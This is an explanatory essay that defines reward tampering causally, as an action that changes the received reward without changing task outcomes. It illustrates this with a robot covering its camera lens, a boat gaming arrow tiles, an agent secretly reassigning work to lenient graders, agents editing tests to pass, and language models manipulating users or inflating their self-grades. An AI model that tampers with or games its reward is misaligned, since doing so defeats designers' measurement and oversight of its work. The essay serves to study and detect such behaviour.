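# A causal definition of reward tampering: changed reward with unchanged task outcomes

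## Received reward, intended task and causal intervention

Reward tampering is a possible failure of machine-learning systems that learn from a reward signal. Such a system tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. Its designers choose the numbers so that a high total corresponds to doing the task well. The system tampers with its reward when it raises the number by interfering with whatever computes or delivers it, instead of by doing the task. An older, looser name for this is wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from biology. In 1954, Olds and Milner placed an electrode in the pleasure centre of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that activated it so much that they forgot to eat and sleep.

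Reward tampering can be defined more precisely in causal terms, by comparing the suspected action with a reference action, such as doing nothing. The suspected action tampers if it changes the probability distribution of the received reward but not the distribution of task outcomes. Applying this test requires knowing which of the two rewards is meant, and what it takes for an action to *change* a probability rather than merely occur when the probability is different.

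### The reward loop and its two rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (here, a program that picks actions) learns from reward. The agent observes the state of its environment and acts. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. This cycle repeats, and the agent's objective is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. The standard mathematical form of this loop, the Markov decision process, rests on the assumption that the designer can attach a reward to every state so that the agent collects the most reward exactly when it completes the task.

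Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption and use two rewards. The received reward, R, is the number that reaches the agent or its training process. The intended reward, R*, is the number the designer would assign to what really happened. To produce R, sensors gather data and a program turns the data into a number. Some systems also have a channel through which a person can correct that program. All of these components are part of the world the agent acts on, so its actions may change them.

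The learning algorithm works only from R. Suppose the average reward climbs from 0.3 to 0.9 over a month of training. The agent may have become good at the task, found an easy behavior that the scoring rule happens to reward, or tampered with the sensor. All three can produce the same reward curve, so telling them apart requires knowing the causal path from the agent's actions to the reward.

### Gaming and tampering

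The literature has separate names for two ways of getting undeserved reward. One is reward gaming, in which an agent collects reward through a flaw in how the reward function is specified, while the reward process stays intact. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, includes one where a boat should sail clockwise round a track and earns reward on arrow tiles along the way. An agent can step back and forth on one arrow tile and collect its reward there without completing a lap. This is gaming because the program correctly applies a reward rule that the designers specified wrongly.

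*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the video game Super Mario World as an example of tampering. The game has a bug that lets a player execute arbitrary code from inside it, and in theory an agent could use the bug to raise its own score. A better scoring rule would not prevent this, because the score would no longer come from the rule. The distinction between gaming and tampering therefore matters when choosing a remedy. The paper treats gaming as solvable in principle by improving the reward model, whereas tampering may require stronger protection of the software and hardware that run the reward model and of the feedback that trains it.

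The two examples are easy to tell apart because they lie far from each other, but cases in between are harder. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies language models that manipulate users into giving good feedback. It calls this "feedback gaming" because the models exploit a flaw in how users give reward and do not alter the users themselves in any deep or lasting way, but it concedes that the mathematics also permits the other description. Whether a manipulated user is a flawed scoring rule or a damaged instrument depends on where the reward process ends, and people can reasonably disagree about that. A test stated in probabilities turns this into a more tractable disagreement about what counts as the outcome of the task.

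### A robot with a camera

In an invented example, a household robot takes one action a day. A camera watches the floor, and at the end of the day the robot receives a reward of 1 if the camera reads "clean" and 0 otherwise. The robot can idle, clean, cover the lens with a picture of a clean floor, or tidy a little and cover the lens. An uncovered camera reads "clean" with probability 0.95 when the floor is clean and 0.10 when it is dirty. A covered camera always reads "clean".

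| Action | Probability that the floor ends clean | Lens | Probability of receiving reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.2 | uncovered | 0.27 |
| Clean | 0.9 | uncovered | 0.865 |
| Cover the lens | 0.2 | covered | 1 |
| Tidy a little and cover the lens | 0.5 | covered | 1 |

The last column is calculated from the others. For idling, add the chance that the camera reads "clean" correctly (0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19) to the chance that it reads "clean" by mistake (0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08), which gives 0.27. For cleaning, the same sum is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865.

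The designer cares about the floor, so the intended reward R* is 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, and the second column also gives the expected value of R*. Because the camera makes errors, received and intended reward differ even when the robot leaves the camera alone. Idling earns slightly more than its intended reward (0.27 against 0.2) and cleaning slightly less (0.865 against 0.9). A gap between R and R* is therefore weak evidence of tampering. It is more worrying that covering the lens earns 0.135 more received reward than cleaning with the lens uncovered, so a learning algorithm that tries all four actions for long enough will favour covering it. The algorithm won't favour either way of covering the lens over the other, since the extra tidying improves the floor but adds nothing to R.

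### What a causal model contains

It is natural to describe one of the robot's strategies as working through the floor and the other as going around it. Structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, express this description mathematically. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines a version with four parts: the variables inside the model (endogenous variables), background factors from outside it (exogenous variables), a function for each endogenous variable that sets its value from other variables and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. All the randomness comes from the background factors, and once their values are set, the functions determine everything else.

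Five variables are enough for the robot example. The first is whether people track mud into the house on a given day, which the table averaged over.

- Day: D is "muddy" or "quiet", with probability 0.5 each.
- Action: A depends on D and on background noise, since the robot may behave differently on muddy days.
- Floor: Z, clean or dirty at the end of the day, depends on A, on D and on noise.
- Lens: C is 1 if A was one of the two covering actions, and 0 otherwise.
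- Reward: R depends on Z, on C and on the camera's random errors. If C is 1, R is 1 whatever the floor looks like.

W is the full state of the world after the action, including the floor and the lens. The rule φ keeps only the part of W that the task is about, and the result, Z = φ(W), is called a task-relevant statistic.

The model's graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the function for the second. The arrows run from D to A and Z, from A to Z and C, and from Z and C to R. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. Two directed paths lead from the action to the reward: A → Z → R, through the floor, and A → C → R, through the lens. A variable in the middle of such a path is a mediator, so Z mediates the effect of honest cleaning on reward, and C mediates the effect of covering the lens. The path through C does not include Z,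 so it is a bypassing path relative to the floor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) stresses that whether an influence in such a graph is direct depends on the chosen set of variables. If the modeller had left out the lens, the same influence would appear as a single arrow from A to R, though the physical setup would be unchanged. Everitt and colleagues point out that a missing path rules out causal influence, but a path doesn't guarantee it, because the function at the end of an arrow may ignore its input. When the lens is covered, for instance, the graph still has an arrow from Z to R, but the floor has no influence on the reward.

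### Intervening and conditioning

Interventions let us define what it means for an action to change a distribution. In a structural causal model, an intervention on a variable replaces that variable's function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. Pearl's notation for this is the do-operator, though the idea dates to the econometrics of the 1940s. To compute P(Z = clean | do(cover)), one replaces the rule by which the robot normally chooses its action with A = cover and runs the rest of the model. The result is an interventional distribution, which describes what happens when the action is set to "cover", whatever would normally have led to it.

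The effects of an intervention travel only forwards along the arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill. Someone who sets the flame by pouring in kerosene and striking a match changes how well the meat cooks, but does not change the gas level, which is upstream of the flame. Similarly, setting A to "cover" by intervention affects the lens and the reward, but gives no evidence about whether the day was muddy.

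Without the *do*, P(Z = clean | A = cover) conditions on the action instead of intervening on it. It is the share of days with a clean floor among the days when the robot happened to cover its lens. This share can be calculated from a log of past behaviour, but it mixes the effect of covering the lens with the reasons for covering it.

The robot shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that when nobody cleans, the floor ends clean with probability 0.05 on a muddy day and 0.35 on a quiet one, which averages to the 0.2 in the table. Suppose also that the log covers a period in which the robot only ever covered the lens or idled, and that it covered the lens on 80% of muddy days and 20% of quiet ones. Muddy and quiet days are equally common, so 80% of the covering days in the log are muddy. Then

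P(clean | cover) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.11,

while

P(clean | do(cover)) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.2.

The two lines differ only in their weights. Conditioning weights each kind of day by its share of the days when the robot covered the lens, while intervening weights it by its share of all days. The robot idled mostly on quiet days, so in the log P(clean | idle) = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.29.

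Covering the lens has no effect on the floor. Under intervention, the probability of a clean floor is 0.2 whether the robot covers the lens or idles, while covering the lens raises the probability of reward from 0.27 to 1. In the log, however, floors ended clean on 11% of covering days and 29% of idling days, because mud influenced both the robot's choice and the floor. A test based on those figures would wrongly find no tampering, since the definition requires the task outcome to stay the same. Statisticians call a common cause like the mud a confounder, and a definition built on conditional probabilities would mix the confounder's effect with the effect of the action.

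The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with the same structure. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which makes her likely to eat bananas and to get migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she ate a banana and about 0.12 given that she did not. When an intervention sets whether she eats a banana, the probability is 0.26 either way, because bananas do not cause migraines.

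Confounding can also reverse a comparison. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments for a chronic disease, where physicians give the better one only to the oldest fifth of patients, who in this model do not recover under either treatment. With the model's free parameter set to 0.2, the better treatment cures 40% of patients when given to all of them, and the worse one cures 20%. In the clinic's records, however, the better treatment has a recovery rate of zero and the worse one 25%. Someone with only the records would pick the wrong treatment, even with plenty of data.

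Logs are still useful if they record whether each day was muddy. We can compute the outcome separately for muddy and quiet days, then average the results, weighting each kind of day by how often it naturally occurs. This recovers 0.2 for both covering and idling. The back-door criterion is the general condition under which such an adjustment works. If nobody recorded the mud, it is safer to run an experiment in which a coin flip, rather than the robot, decides each day's action. Randomising physically removes D's influence on A, just as the do-operator removes the arrow from D to A in the graph. Over enough days, the observed frequencies then approach the interventional probabilities that the test requires.

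## The definition, condition by condition

The definition of reward tampering starts from a causal model of the agent and its surroundings. It also needs a history h (everything that has happened up to the moment of choice), a task-relevant statistic φ of the world state W, and a reference action a0. Relative to these, an action a tampers with the reward if two conditions hold:

1. P(φ(W) | do(a), h) = P(φ(W) | do(a0), h)
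2. P(R | do(a), h) ≠ P(R | do(a0), h)

Condition 1, the unchanged-outcome condition, requires every task outcome to be exactly as likely under a as under a0. Condition 2, the changed-reward condition, requires at least one value of the received reward to be more or less likely under a than under a0. If an action changes both the reward and the task outcome, the reward counts as earned. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong mentions a closely related informal idea, in which the agent changes a measured value without changing the thing being measured. He considers this correct but too narrow to cover every case of wireheading.

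For the robot with the camera, suppose φ records only whether the floor is clean at the end of the day, and idling is the reference action. Covering the lens leaves the chance of a clean floor at 0.2 and raises the expected reward from 0.27 to 1.00, so it meets both conditions and is tampering. Cleaning raises the expected reward to 0.865, but it also raises the chance of a clean floor to 0.9, so it fails the unchanged-outcome condition and its reward counts as earned. Idling can't be tampering because it is the reference action. Tidying a little and covering the lens raises the chance of a clean floor to 0.5, so it doesn't meet the definition, even though the lens is covered just as completely.

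### What each ingredient does

Without the changed-reward condition, any useless action would count as tampering. For example, a robot that spun in place all day would leave the floor in the same state as if it had idled, and would get the same reward. The unchanged-outcome condition keeps the definition from covering every action that affects the reward, including cleaning.

Researchers already combine the two ideas when they test reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a test that rewrites the preferred answer in a pair to neutralise features such as formatting, wordiness and tone while keeping its task-relevant content, then measures how much the score gap to the rejected answer changes. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a reward model that has wrongly learned to reward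 length. Human preference in the simulation depends only on content, so padding an answer without changing its content raises its reward by the learned weight on length times the added length, but doesn't make it better.

Both of these tests hold the content of each individual answer fixed, which is stricter than condition 1. Condition 1 requires only that the distribution of outcomes stay the same. An action would still satisfy it if it left the floor dirty on some days when it would have ended clean, and clean on equally many days when it would have ended dirty. A practical reason to accept the weaker requirement is that experiments on the robot can only estimate distributions. A researcher can score two versions of the same answer, but can't run the same day twice, once with the lens covered and once without.

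The statistic φ is necessary because the full world state W includes the reward machinery. The picture on the lens is part of W, so if condition 1 compared whole world states, covering the lens would change the outcome and could never be tampering. Everitt and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of what the camera shows. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so a picture there leaves the camera's relation to the full state intact but breaks the relation between its reading and the features of the world that matter for the task.

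The history matters because one action can have opposite effects on different days. Suppose the picture stays on the lens until the robot removes it, and half of all days begin with the lens covered. Suppose also that the robot can flip the picture's state, putting it on if it is off and taking it off if it is on. Flipping raises the chance of reward from 0.27 to 1 on a day that begins uncovered and lowers it from 1 to 0.27 on a day that begins covered. In both cases, flipping leaves the floor the same as idling does, so with the history in the definition, flipping meets both conditions every day. But averaged over all days, the chance of reward is 0.635 whether the robot flips or idles, so under a definition without h, flipping would not be tampering.

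### How the verdict depends on φ

The choice of statistic φ can change whether the same behaviour counts as tampering. If φ records what the camera reads instead of the state of the floor, covering the lens raises the chance of a "clean" outcome from 0.27 to 1, and the resulting reward counts as earned. If φ gives every world the same value, Condition 1 always holds, and even cleaning counts as tampering.

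If one statistic is a function of another, Z′ = g(Z), then two actions that give Z the same distribution also give Z′ the same distribution. Using a less detailed statistic can therefore add tampering verdicts but can't remove any.

*Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) describes an AI that receives its reward when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. If the developers want the button to signal good behaviour, this is wireheading. If the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that he will go away, the AI has done what they wanted, with the same software and the same behaviour. In the terms used here, φ records good behaviour in the first case and the button press in the second.

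The choice of φ also affects the boundary between tampering and reward gaming. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) considers an AI that makes a diamond appear to be in a vault when it isn't. The AI has tampered with the inputs to the reward function if the developers' written reward is for a diamond in the vault, but it has gamed a badly specified reward if the written reward is for the appearance of one.

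The choice of φ also determines how the definition classifies the boat that steps back and forth on one arrow tile. If φ counts completed laps, the boat is tampering under the two conditions, because it collects more reward than it would by standing still while the lap count stays at zero. If φ counts visits to arrow tiles, which the designers' rule rewards, the outcome has changed and the boat is only gaming. The two conditions separate gaming from tampering only when φ includes the features that the reward rule responds to by design.

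### How the verdict depends on a0

The table shows whether three of the robot's actions count as reward tampering under each of three reference actions. Here φ records the state of the floor.

| Action | Relative to idling | Relative to cleaning | Relative to covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | same action | not tampering: floor differs | tampering |
| Clean | not tampering: floor differs | same action | not tampering: floor differs |
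| Cover the lens | tampering | not tampering: floor differs | same action |

Covering the lens is not tampering relative to cleaning, because it makes the floor much less likely to end up clean. A designer who makes the natural choice of good work as the reference would therefore miss the case the definition was meant to catch. An action can count as tampering only relative to a reference action that produces the same task outcomes. The top right entry, where idling counts as tampering relative to covering, also looks odd. This happens because the two conditions are symmetric, so if they hold for a relative to a0, they also hold for a0 relative to a.

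Outcomes are easy to match in some systems. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) analyses a language model whose action consists of an answer and a grade that the model gives itself. The grade is the model's reward. If φ is the quality of the answer, the natural reference for an answer with a top grade is the same answer with an honest grade. Quality is then identical, so any difference in reward comes from the grading.

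When the action has no such parts, the usual baseline is doing nothing. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, discusses measuring an agent's impact by comparing the world in which it acts with one in which it does nothing or takes some safe action. The safe action is a useful alternative because inaction can be a poor baseline. In a gridworld that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent starts with a faulty reward function, which gets corrected only if the agent visits the user. The safe policy is to go to the user and stay there.

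Inaction is also a poor baseline when the reward process breaks down by itself. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) present a simulation platform where agents can physically interfere with their own feedback. They say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to preserve the conditions that the feedback needs, and they recommend comparing both corruption and task performance with a baseline agent. Under the two conditions, the distinction depends on the choice of reference action. Suppose a loose picture will slide over the robot's lens unless the robot pushes it back. If the reference action is idling, letting the picture slide is not tampering, but if the reference action is pushing it back, idling meets both conditions and so it counts as tampering. The probabilities don't determine which reference action to use, so someone has to decide whether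 keeping the lens clear is part of the robot's job.

### Any change or a higher average

Any change in the distribution of reward satisfies condition 2, including a decrease. If a picture already covers the lens when the day begins, removing it lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.27 but leaves the chance of a clean floor at 0.2, so repairing the camera counts as tampering relative to idling.

A narrower version of the definition replaces condition 2 with a rise in the average:

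E[R | do(a), h] > E[R | do(a0), h].

This version excludes the repair. It is also no longer symmetric, so idling does not count as tampering relative to covering. It better matches the reasons for worrying about tampering, too. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) also uses averages, comparing the expected return under a proxy reward with the expected return under the true one.

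The narrower, higher-average version misses interference that doesn't change the average reward. This can't happen with the robot, because its reward is always 0 or 1, and changing the probability of either also changes the average. But suppose a system that would have received a steady reward of 0.5 replaces its sensor with a coin flip that gives 0 or 1. The average is still 0.5, but the reward no longer carries any information about the task. The any-change version counts this as tampering, so it is better for checking whether a reward process is intact. The higher-average version is better for predicting which kinds of interference a learning algorithm will reinforce.

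The strict equality in condition 1 may need loosening as well. If the robot tracks a little mud across the room on its way to the camera and the chance of a clean floor falls from 0.2 to 0.199, covering the lens no longer meets the condition. A workable version would let the two outcome distributions differ by some small amount, and whether an action counts as reward tampering would then also depend on that amount.

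### Policies and longer periods

The same conditions can be used to compare policies instead of single actions. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each situation, and do(π) replaces the agent's own way of choosing with that rule. Skalse and colleagues' definition is also about policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it relative to an environment and a set of policies, and one of its proofs uses a set of only two, an optimised policy and a reference policy.

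Comparing whole policies can hide tampering. Suppose the robot covers the lens on muddy days and cleans on quiet ones, and that cleaning works equally well on both. The chance of a clean floor is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.475, compared with 0.2 for a robot that always idles. Because this outcome differs, the policy does not count as tampering, even though the robot covers the lens half the time. Its expected reward is 0.9325, more than it would get by cleaning every day. If each action is judged separately, covering the lens on a muddy day is tampering, because it raises the chance of reward from 0.1425 to 1 compared with idling, while the chance of a clean floor stays at 0.05.

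A better reference policy removes the problem. It follows the robot's inclination except when the robot is about to cover the lens, and then it idles. Bareinboim and colleagues analyse policies of this kind, which take the agent's own inclination as an input. The chance of a clean floor under this policy is also 0.475, but the expected reward is only about 0.504. Both conditions therefore hold, and the robot's policy as a whole now counts as tampering. However, whoever builds this reference policy must already suspect that the robot tampers by covering the lens.

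Tampering can also have a delayed effect on the reward. If the robot covers the lens just after the camera has taken the day's reading, neither the floor nor the reward changes that day, so a one-day test would not detect the tampering. Over a week in which the robot does nothing else, covering the lens raises its expected total reward from 1.89 to 6.27 and leaves the floors the same. The REALab platform includes both short-lived and lasting interference. One of its devices stores the reward as the distance between two blocks. Moving one block corrupts the reading only until the system next writes a value, while moving the other shifts every later reading.

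When R covers a whole week, φ must too. Suppose the robot spends the first day laying a doormat, which leaves that day's floor unchanged but raises the chance of a clean floor to 0.5 on each of the other six days. The expected total reward rises from 1.89 to 3.42. If φ includes only the first day's floor, the definition wrongly counts laying the doormat as tampering, because the reward changes and φ does not. Including all seven floors in φ avoids this error.

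A long period causes a separate problem if the agent is still learning. A robot that gets full reward for covering the lens will learn to stop cleaning, which leaves later floors dirtier. The outcomes then differ, so condition 1 fails and the tampering no longer meets the definition because of the damage it caused. To avoid this, the comparison has to vary only the first action, a or a0, and have the agent follow the same policy for the rest of the period in both cases.

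### Intent and harm

Neither condition depends on why the agent acted. A robot that knocks the picture over the lens while exploring at random is tampering, and so is one that does it after working out the benefit. Kumar and colleagues point out that random exploration can corrupt feedback even when an agent's design gives it no incentive to tamper. An agent can also have an incentive to cover its lens and never do it. Ward and colleagues say that intentional manipulation depends on the agent's subjective causal model, the one it bases its decisions on. The definition instead uses a causal model of how the world actually works, whatever the agent believes.

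Neither condition refers to harm. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) examines agents that submit solutions to problems with automated tests, and counts prohibited changes to the tests as reward hacking even when the submitted solution is correct. The two conditions classify some of these changes differently. Let φ indicate whether the solution is correct, and let the reference action be to submit the same solution with the tests intact. If a correct solution would have passed anyway, editing the tests does not change the reward and is not tampering. If the solution is wrong and the edit turns a fail into a pass, the edit is tampering. Deleting a faulty test that was rejecting a correct solution is also tampering, even though the agent then receives the reward its designers intended.

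## What unchanged outcomes reveal about causal paths

The robot that covers its lens changes its reward without changing the task outcomes, and it does so through a causal path that bypasses the task. But inferring such a path from a changed reward and unchanged outcomes requires an assumption about how outcomes lead to rewards, and that assumption can be false even when nobody has interfered with the reward process.

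### A fixed rule from outcomes to rewards

The assumption is that reward depends on the action only through the task outcome Z, so that once we know the outcome, the action tells us nothing more about the reward. There is then a single rule k such that, for every action a and every outcome z that can occur under it,

P(r | do(a), z) = k(r | z).

The history h is the same for every action in a comparison, so the formulas here leave it out. For an uncovered camera, k gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 after a clean floor and 0.10 after a dirty one. This rule is the intended reading rule k*, which applies when the reward process works as designed. The argument works for any fixed rule, including a badly designed one.

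To find the overall probability of a reward r, multiply the chance of each outcome by the chance of r given that outcome, and add up the results:

P(r | do(a)) = Σ_z P(z | do(a)) k(r | z).

The action appears on the right-hand side only in P(z | do(a)). If a and the reference action a0 give Z the same distribution, the two sums are equal, so R has the same distribution under both. For example, if mopping and vacuuming each leave the floor clean with probability 0.9, an uncovered camera gives reward with probability 0.865 in either case. So under a fixed rule, no action can meet both conditions of the definition.

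If an action meets both conditions, the assumption is therefore false, and the reward must have a different distribution under a than under a0 after at least one task outcome. Covering the lens raises the probability of reward from 0.95 to 1 after a clean floor and from 0.10 to 1 after a dirty one. Weighted by how often each kind of floor occurs, these increases are 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72. They add up to the full rise from 0.27 to 1, and nearly all of it comes from dirty floors.

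### When outcomes are only nearly the same

Exact equality of two distributions is rare in practice, so it helps to know how much the reward could change under a fixed rule when the outcomes differ a little. Write p(z) for the probability of outcome z under a, and q(z) for its probability under a0. The total variation distance between them is

d(p, q) = ½ Σ_z |p(z) − q(z)|.

The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. With only two outcomes, such as a clean and a dirty floor, it is the difference between the probabilities that p and q give to either one.

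Let m(z) be the average reward after outcome z under the fixed rule, and suppose all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, with midpoint c. Then

E[R | do(a)] − E[R | do(a0)] = Σ_z (p(z) − q(z)) m(z) = Σ_z (p(z) − q(z)) (m(z) − c).

Subtracting c makes no difference because p and q both add up to 1. Each m(z) is within half the range of c, so the size of the sum is at most ½ (r_max − r_min) Σ_z |p(z) − q(z)|. In other words,

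|E[R | do(a)] − E[R | do(a0)]| ≤ (r_max − r_min) × d(p, q).

The robot that tracks mud across the room on its way to the camera lowers the chance of a clean floor from 0.2 to 0.199. The distance is 0.001 and the reward ranges from 0 to 1, so the expected reward could change by at most 0.001 under a fixed rule, but it rises by 0.73. The bound is thus a way to handle small differences in outcome without choosing a tolerance in advance.

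It also helps with the robot that tidies a little and covers the lens, which doesn't meet the definition because the floor improves. The distance from idling is 0.3, but the reward again rises by 0.73, so the rule must have changed. Honest cleaning passes because the distance is 0.7 and the reward rises by only 0.595.

The increase in reward can stay within the bound even when the reward process has been tampered with. If the robot cleans every day and also covers the lens on half of those days, its expected reward is 0.9325. That is 0.6625 more than for idling, which is still under the bound of 0.7. A designer who knows how accurate the camera is can lower the bound to 0.595 by replacing the full range of R with the range of m(z), which is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. The increase of 0.6625 then exceeds the bound.

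### Generous and strict graders

Even a clear violation of the fixed rule doesn't prove that a bypassing path exists. Suppose an agent has time to finish half of its tasks. Each task already has a grader, and half the graders are generous while the rest are strict. Finished work earns 1.0 from a generous grader and 0.4 from a strict one, and unfinished work earns 0. The reference action is to finish the tasks with strict graders, and the suspected action is to finish those with generous graders.

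| | Finish strict graders' tasks | Finish generous graders' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, all tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Mean reward, all tasks | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Completion, generous graders' tasks | 0% | 100% |
| Mean reward, generous graders' tasks | 0 | 1.0 |
| Completion, strict graders' tasks | 100% | 0% |
| Mean reward, strict graders' tasks | 0.4 | 0 |

If φ records only whether a task is finished, the switch meets both conditions and counts as tampering. But the agent did nothing to the graders, who mark as they did before, and it earned all its reward by completing work. In the causal graph, the action A and the grader's type G both have arrows into completion Z, and Z and G both have arrows into the reward R. The only directed path from A to R goes through Z.

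The fixed-rule assumption fails here because finished work earns an average of 0.4 under one action and 1.0 under the other. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out the graphical test that explains this, called d-separation. Completion (Z) is a collider, a variable where two arrows meet, in this case from the agent's choice (A) and the grader's type (G): A → Z ← G. The choice and the grader's type are independent overall, but they become dependent among tasks with the same completion status. If you know that a task is finished and which tasks the agent chose to do, you can work out what kind of grader the task has, and therefore what it will earn.

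So the fixed-rule assumption claims both that no path from the action to the reward bypasses Z and that Z and R have no unaccounted-for common cause. When an action changes the reward but not the task outcomes, at least one of these claims is false. In the robot example, the second claim holds because mud affects the camera's reading only through the floor. That claim would be false if people tracking in mud also splashed the lens.

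Randomising the action doesn't solve this problem. A coin flip can remove the common causes of the action and the floor, but *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) points out that common causes of the mediator and the final outcome remain, because the experimenter has not randomised the mediator. Here the mediator is completion. Even if the experimenter flipped a coin to decide which graders' tasks the agent does, the mean rewards would still be 0.2 and 0.5.

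Medical statisticians have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for a later outcome such as survival. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, one of the criteria Prentice proposed in 1989 is that the surrogate should have the same effect on the true endpoint in each treatment group. This criterion is close to the fixed-rule assumption if the surrogate is treated as the task outcome and the true endpoint as the reward. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the statistical model behind Prentice's criteria leaves out common causes of the two endpoints, and that conditioning on a surrogate is not the same as controlling it experimentally.

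### Comparing within grader type

One remedy is to apply the definition separately to each type of grader. As the table shows, completion then differs in both groups, so the unchanged-outcome condition fails and the agent's reward counts as earned. If grader type is the only common cause of completion and reward, the original proof works within each group, though the rule k(r | z, g) may differ between groups.

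The grouping must use something the action can't change. Suppose instead that the agent finishes half of the tasks assigned to each type of grader, then secretly reassigns all the finished ones to generous graders, leaving the strict graders with the unfinished ones. The reassignment raises the mean reward from 0.35 to 0.5. This time there is a bypassing path, because the action changes the grader and the grader affects the reward.

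Grouping tasks by their original grader shows that the reassignment changes reward but not completion. Completion is 50% in both groups with or without the reassignment, but the mean reward for tasks that began with strict graders rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Grouping tasks by their final grader makes completion appear to change in both groups, because the generous graders now receive only finished work and the strict graders only unfinished work.

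### Requiring the same outcome in every case

If nobody recorded which graders were generous, a stricter condition can take the place of grouping. Let u stand for everything about a case that the action does not influence, including the type of grader, and let Z_a(u) be the outcome in that case if the agent takes action a. The stricter condition is that

Z_a(u) = Z_a0(u) for every case u.

If no path bypasses Z, the reward in each case is a function of the outcome and the background factors: R_a(u) = g(Z_a(u), u). If the outcome is the same under both actions, the reward must be too. This holds even if Z and R have common causes, because those are part of u, which does not vary between the two actions. So if the reward changes while the outcome in every case stays the same, some path must bypass Z. Switching to tasks with generous graders doesn't meet this stricter condition, because it changes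 whether each task gets done.

An ordinary experiment can't supply the knowledge this proof requires, because nobody can run the same day or task twice. Bareinboim and colleagues divide causal questions into three layers called seeing, doing and imagining. Doing covers the distribution of outcomes under an action, while imagining covers what would have happened in the same case under a different action. *Informed decision‐making* describes the same limitation in clinical trials, where researchers can observe each participant's outcome under only one of the treatments.

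We can sometimes support the claim in other ways. A simulator can replay an episode with the same random numbers and a different action. In the household example, we can argue from the mechanism, because putting a picture on the lens doesn't touch the floor.

An analysis can also look only at the cases where the outcome stays the same, without requiring it to stay the same in every case. Frangakis and Rubin (2002) introduced the general method in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*. It groups cases by the outcomes they would have under each of the two treatments. *Hard, harder, hardest* explains how the method applies to surrogate endpoints. With a good surrogate, the treatment should have little or no effect on the final outcome among patients whose surrogate it leaves unchanged.

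Suppose the robot tidies a little and covers the lens, and that tidying never makes a clean floor dirty. Whether the robot does this or idles, the floor is clean on 20% of days and dirty on 50%. On the other 30%, it is clean only because of the tidying. On the 70% of days when the floor is the same either way, idling earns an average reward of (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) / 0.7, or about 0.34, while covering the lens earns 1. Some causal path from the robot's actions to its reward must therefore bypass the floor, even though the overall distribution of floors has changed.

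Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, notes that data generally can't establish which group a case belongs to. He objects to using the method to study mediation because it leaves out every case that the action affects both through the mediator and around it, such as the 30% of days when the robot both improves the floor and fools the camera. If an action changes the outcome at least slightly in every case, no cases are left to compare. The method can therefore reveal a path that bypasses the mediator, but it measures a direct effect across all cases poorly.

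### Bypassing effects that cancel

The definition can also miss causal paths that bypass the task outcome. Suppose the robot covers the lens and damages the program that turns camera readings into rewards, so that a reading of "clean" produces a reward only 27% of the time. Covering the lens by itself would raise the chance of reward from 0.27 to 1, and the damage brings it back down to 0.27. The floor and the reward distribution are then the same as if the robot had idled, so the changed-reward condition fails. The definition therefore doesn't count this as tampering, even though the reward no longer depends on the floor.

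The changes in reward cancel only on average. After a clean floor, the chance of reward falls from 0.95 to 0.27, and after a dirty one it rises from 0.10 to 0.27. Comparing rewards separately for each outcome would reveal this, but that comparison can mislead when outcome and reward have a common cause, as the graders show. Grouping the days by whether they were muddy is safer, because the robot can't influence that. On muddy days the chance of reward rises from 0.1425 to 0.27, and on quiet days it falls from 0.3975 to 0.27. On both kinds of day, the robot's action meets both conditions.

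An effect that bypasses the task can also offset one that runs through it. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* diagrams a treatment that affects survival both directly and through the surrogate. If the direct effect is harmful, it can cancel the benefit through the surrogate. A robot that cleaned the floor well but damaged its reward program by just the right amount would receive the same reward as if it had idled. An unchanged reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward process is intact.

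### Bypassing the task but not the world

All these bypassing paths run through the physical world, because the world state W includes the reward machinery. Tampering bypasses Z, the part of the world that the task is about.

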